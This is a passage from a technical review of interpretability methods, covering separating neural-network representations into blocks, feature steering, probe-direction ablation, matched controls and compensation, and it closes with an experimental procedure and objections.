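| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most other image models showed the same order. ResNets were the exception, with ratios below 1.3 even after a linear map. After a reordering, the syntax block in the language model GPT-2 XL had no advantage in finding sentences with the same grammar. The meaning block found 85% fewer first-place matches than the syntax block after a rotation and 95% fewer after a linear map.

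These results show that a linear map can sort the information into separate blocks, but not that the models use the blocks separately, because nobody removed a block while a model was performing a task. Saha and colleagues describe the vision and language results, too, as dissociations under ablation, but they list as a next step removing the content block and checking whether the model fails to recognise objects but can still judge textures.

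### Steering one concept and measuring the others

Mueller and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence in the same language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They first measured how well each sparse-autoencoder feature predicted each of four concepts. A feature's disentanglement score is 1 if it helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally useful for predicting all four. Completeness measures whether one feature is enough to predict a concept. Disentanglement was high but completeness was low, and most types of autoencoder needed about ten features to capture a concept well.

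They then steered the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "science" or "past tense", by setting it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the final layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Two ratios summarise the result:

- Selectivity is the change in the intended value divided by the summed changes in the values of other concepts.
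- Independence is the same change divided by the summed changes that the other concepts' features cause in that value.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and autoencoders, and average independence from 0.23 to 0.76. If all 11 concept values enter the sums, this selectivity means a typical side effect was roughly 15% to 50% as large as the intended effect. Some features were much more selective, with values up to 1.29.

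The features that detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen by their estimated effect on the output. The effects were larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

The example of sentiment and tense shows how a feature can pass the correlational test and fail this one. The probe (1, −5.67) reads sentiment and ignores tense, but pushing the activation along it changes the tense readout 98% as much as the sentiment readout, in the opposite direction. How well a vector reads one concept is therefore a poor guide to the effects of pushing along it. Autoencoders learn separate vectors for reading and writing, so the calculation does not carry over exactly, but a feature that reads only one concept can still change others when it is pushed.

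Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. They call such features disjoint, but disjoint features are not necessarily independent. Suppose a sentiment feature raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, and a tense feature raises tense by 3. If steering both raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 4, the effects add exactly, even though the sentiment feature also changes tense.

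The study used short artificial sentences, only four concepts, and activations of five times the maximum, which is far outside the normal range. It therefore gives no estimate of how often concepts in ordinary text can be detected separately but not controlled separately, or the reverse.

### Checking that the removal worked

Researchers often test whether a network needs a concept by subtracting the activation's component along the probe's direction and checking whether performance falls. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this often removes none of the information about the concept. If a layer stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. The network then fails if it used the first copy and succeeds if it used the second, but neither result shows whether it needed y.

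Jiang tested this in five types of small network on three tasks: tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones, combining permutations, and counting bracket depth. Each pairing of network and task was run with four seeds, for 60 cases in total. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original score in 58 of the 60 cases.

Jiang then removed one probe direction after another, refitting the probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions had been removed. Removing a single direction had reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9% on the first two tasks. Removing the whole subspace reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

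In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found single axes that predicted motion and colour well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76), but removing either axis changed accuracy by less than half a point. The networks still needed information about motion and colour, as removing whole blocks showed.

Jiang's check has limits:

- On the bracket task, probes still beat chance when 100 directions were gone, and removing 100 random directions cost 31% to 64% by itself. At 32 directions the comparison was clearer, with losses of 83% and 4% in the transformer.
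- In two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, removing 256 of 768 directions cost 89% and 71% on the odd-or-even task, but only 4 of 16 runs in these models reached chance within that budget.
- Results varied widely between seeds. In one network, probes fell to chance after 23 directions and the network still solved the task.
- A concept may survive in a nonlinear form that no linear probe detects.

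Jiang's test also covers only one target property. A double dissociation requires a second property, B, to survive the removal of the first, A, and each additional direction removed to erase A makes damage to B more likely. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness, which measures how fully it removes the target property, and selectivity, which measures how well it leaves other properties intact. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 give 0.45. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but still scores badly because its completeness is low.

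### Controls of equal size

Random controls should match the amount of activity removed as well as the number of directions. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B while it judged statements true or false. Removing features important to both a truth probe and the model changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On statements not used to choose the features, the gap between the first two groups was narrower, and the three rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. Every answer was still "true" or "false", so the removals had not simply broken the model.

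The random features were a weak control. Removing them hardly changed the model's output probabilities, probably because most autoencoder features are inactive on any one input. Jiang also removed random directions with about the same variance as the probe's direction, which caused a drop of at most 0.4%. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same idea to whole blocks of an image model. Its controls change the activation at the same position and by the same length as removing the block does, but in a way unrelated to what the block computed.

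### Compensation

A network may still perform a task after losing a part it normally uses, because other parts compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts were already counteracting the removed signal and stop when it is gone, rather than switching on in response to the damage.

In four language models, they set one or two neurons that carry the true-or-false decision to a series of values. At a dose of 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component was close to a straight line,

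contribution = c + g × dose.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope g reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope offsets part of the main neuron's contribution. For example, if the main neuron contributes 8 × dose and a later one contributes −2 × dose, removing the signal lowers the total by 6 × dose, although the main neuron was contributing 8 × dose.

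Partial removal can therefore help distinguish two kinds of compensation. A response that changes steadily with the amount removed suggests that later components were already opposing the removed part, while a response that begins only beyond some threshold suggests a backup that switches on. Most of the evidence comes from the true-or-false task, where the researchers chose later components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. On a different task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten components that the intervention could reach also responded linearly, all with negative slopes. How often compensation works this way elsewhere is unknown.

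### The procedure

1. Choose two tasks that the intact network performs well, and write down which computations they might share.
2. Split the data into three sets: one for learning the decomposition, one for choosing block sizes and other settings, and one for the final test.
3. Learn a reordering, a rotation and a linear map, and record the condition number of the linear map. Read and modify the same activation, since software for some architectures returns the residual stream at different points.
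4. Remove block A in the running network, measure both tasks, and do the same for block B.
5. Fit new probes after each removal. The target should be unreadable and the other concept still readable.
6. Repeat the removals with random subspaces of equal dimension and with others that contain equal variance, and repeat the learning step with shuffled labels.
7. Remove the remainder and measure both tasks.
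8. To check for compensation, shrink each block to 75%, 50% and 25% before removing it fully, and track the later components. Also remove the block together with each suspected backup. If the joint loss is much larger than the sum of the separate losses, one was covering for the other.
9. Report all the accuracies alongside the index, and the strictest level at which the dissociation appears.

### Objections to the test

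A flexible map might create a separation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues tested for this on the motion and colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same stretching and 0.010 for maps learned from shuffled labels. The method also failed, as it should, to separate pairs of tasks that share a computation, where the best index across all settings was 0.052. In an image model, the method separated the content of stylised digits from their style but not from their category, which the content determines.

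The linear-map values of 0.47 and 0.70 are also the best across several settings, so they overstate the typical result. But the scores for overlapping tasks were selected the same way and were still near zero, so selection cannot explain the whole effect. A more serious concern is that some maps for the image model had condition numbers around 10,000. Such a map magnifies some directions about 10,000 times more than others, so slight noise in the activations could overwhelm a block that depends on the magnified directions. Saha and colleagues report successful separations across a wide range of condition numbers, but they do not say what each level of modularity implies for robustness.

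Removal can also put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof for replacing single coordinates. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper also reports unnatural activations after three common kinds of intervention in real models.

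Some departures from the representation's natural range are harmless because they do not affect later layers. Others activate pathways that the network does not normally use, and the resulting behaviour can appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising interventions that leave the natural range, which they describe as a first step.

A double dissociation, where removing each part harms mainly its own task, is some evidence against general damage, which would harm both tasks. In the motion and colour networks, removing the motion block lowered motion accuracy to about chance and colour accuracy by less than 4 points. The drop in motion accuracy looks like the result of missing information, because a misleading signal would probably push accuracy below chance. Replacing the block with its average, or with its value from another input, would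 test this further.

Finally, a dissociation between two tasks is weak evidence about the rest of the network. Saha and colleagues examined three of the 55 possible pairs of eleven tasks, and only the pair without shared computation dissociated. Removing the remainder lowered the performance of the motion and colour networks by about 15 points on both tasks, and Saha and colleagues conclude that the remainder contains shared or redundant information.
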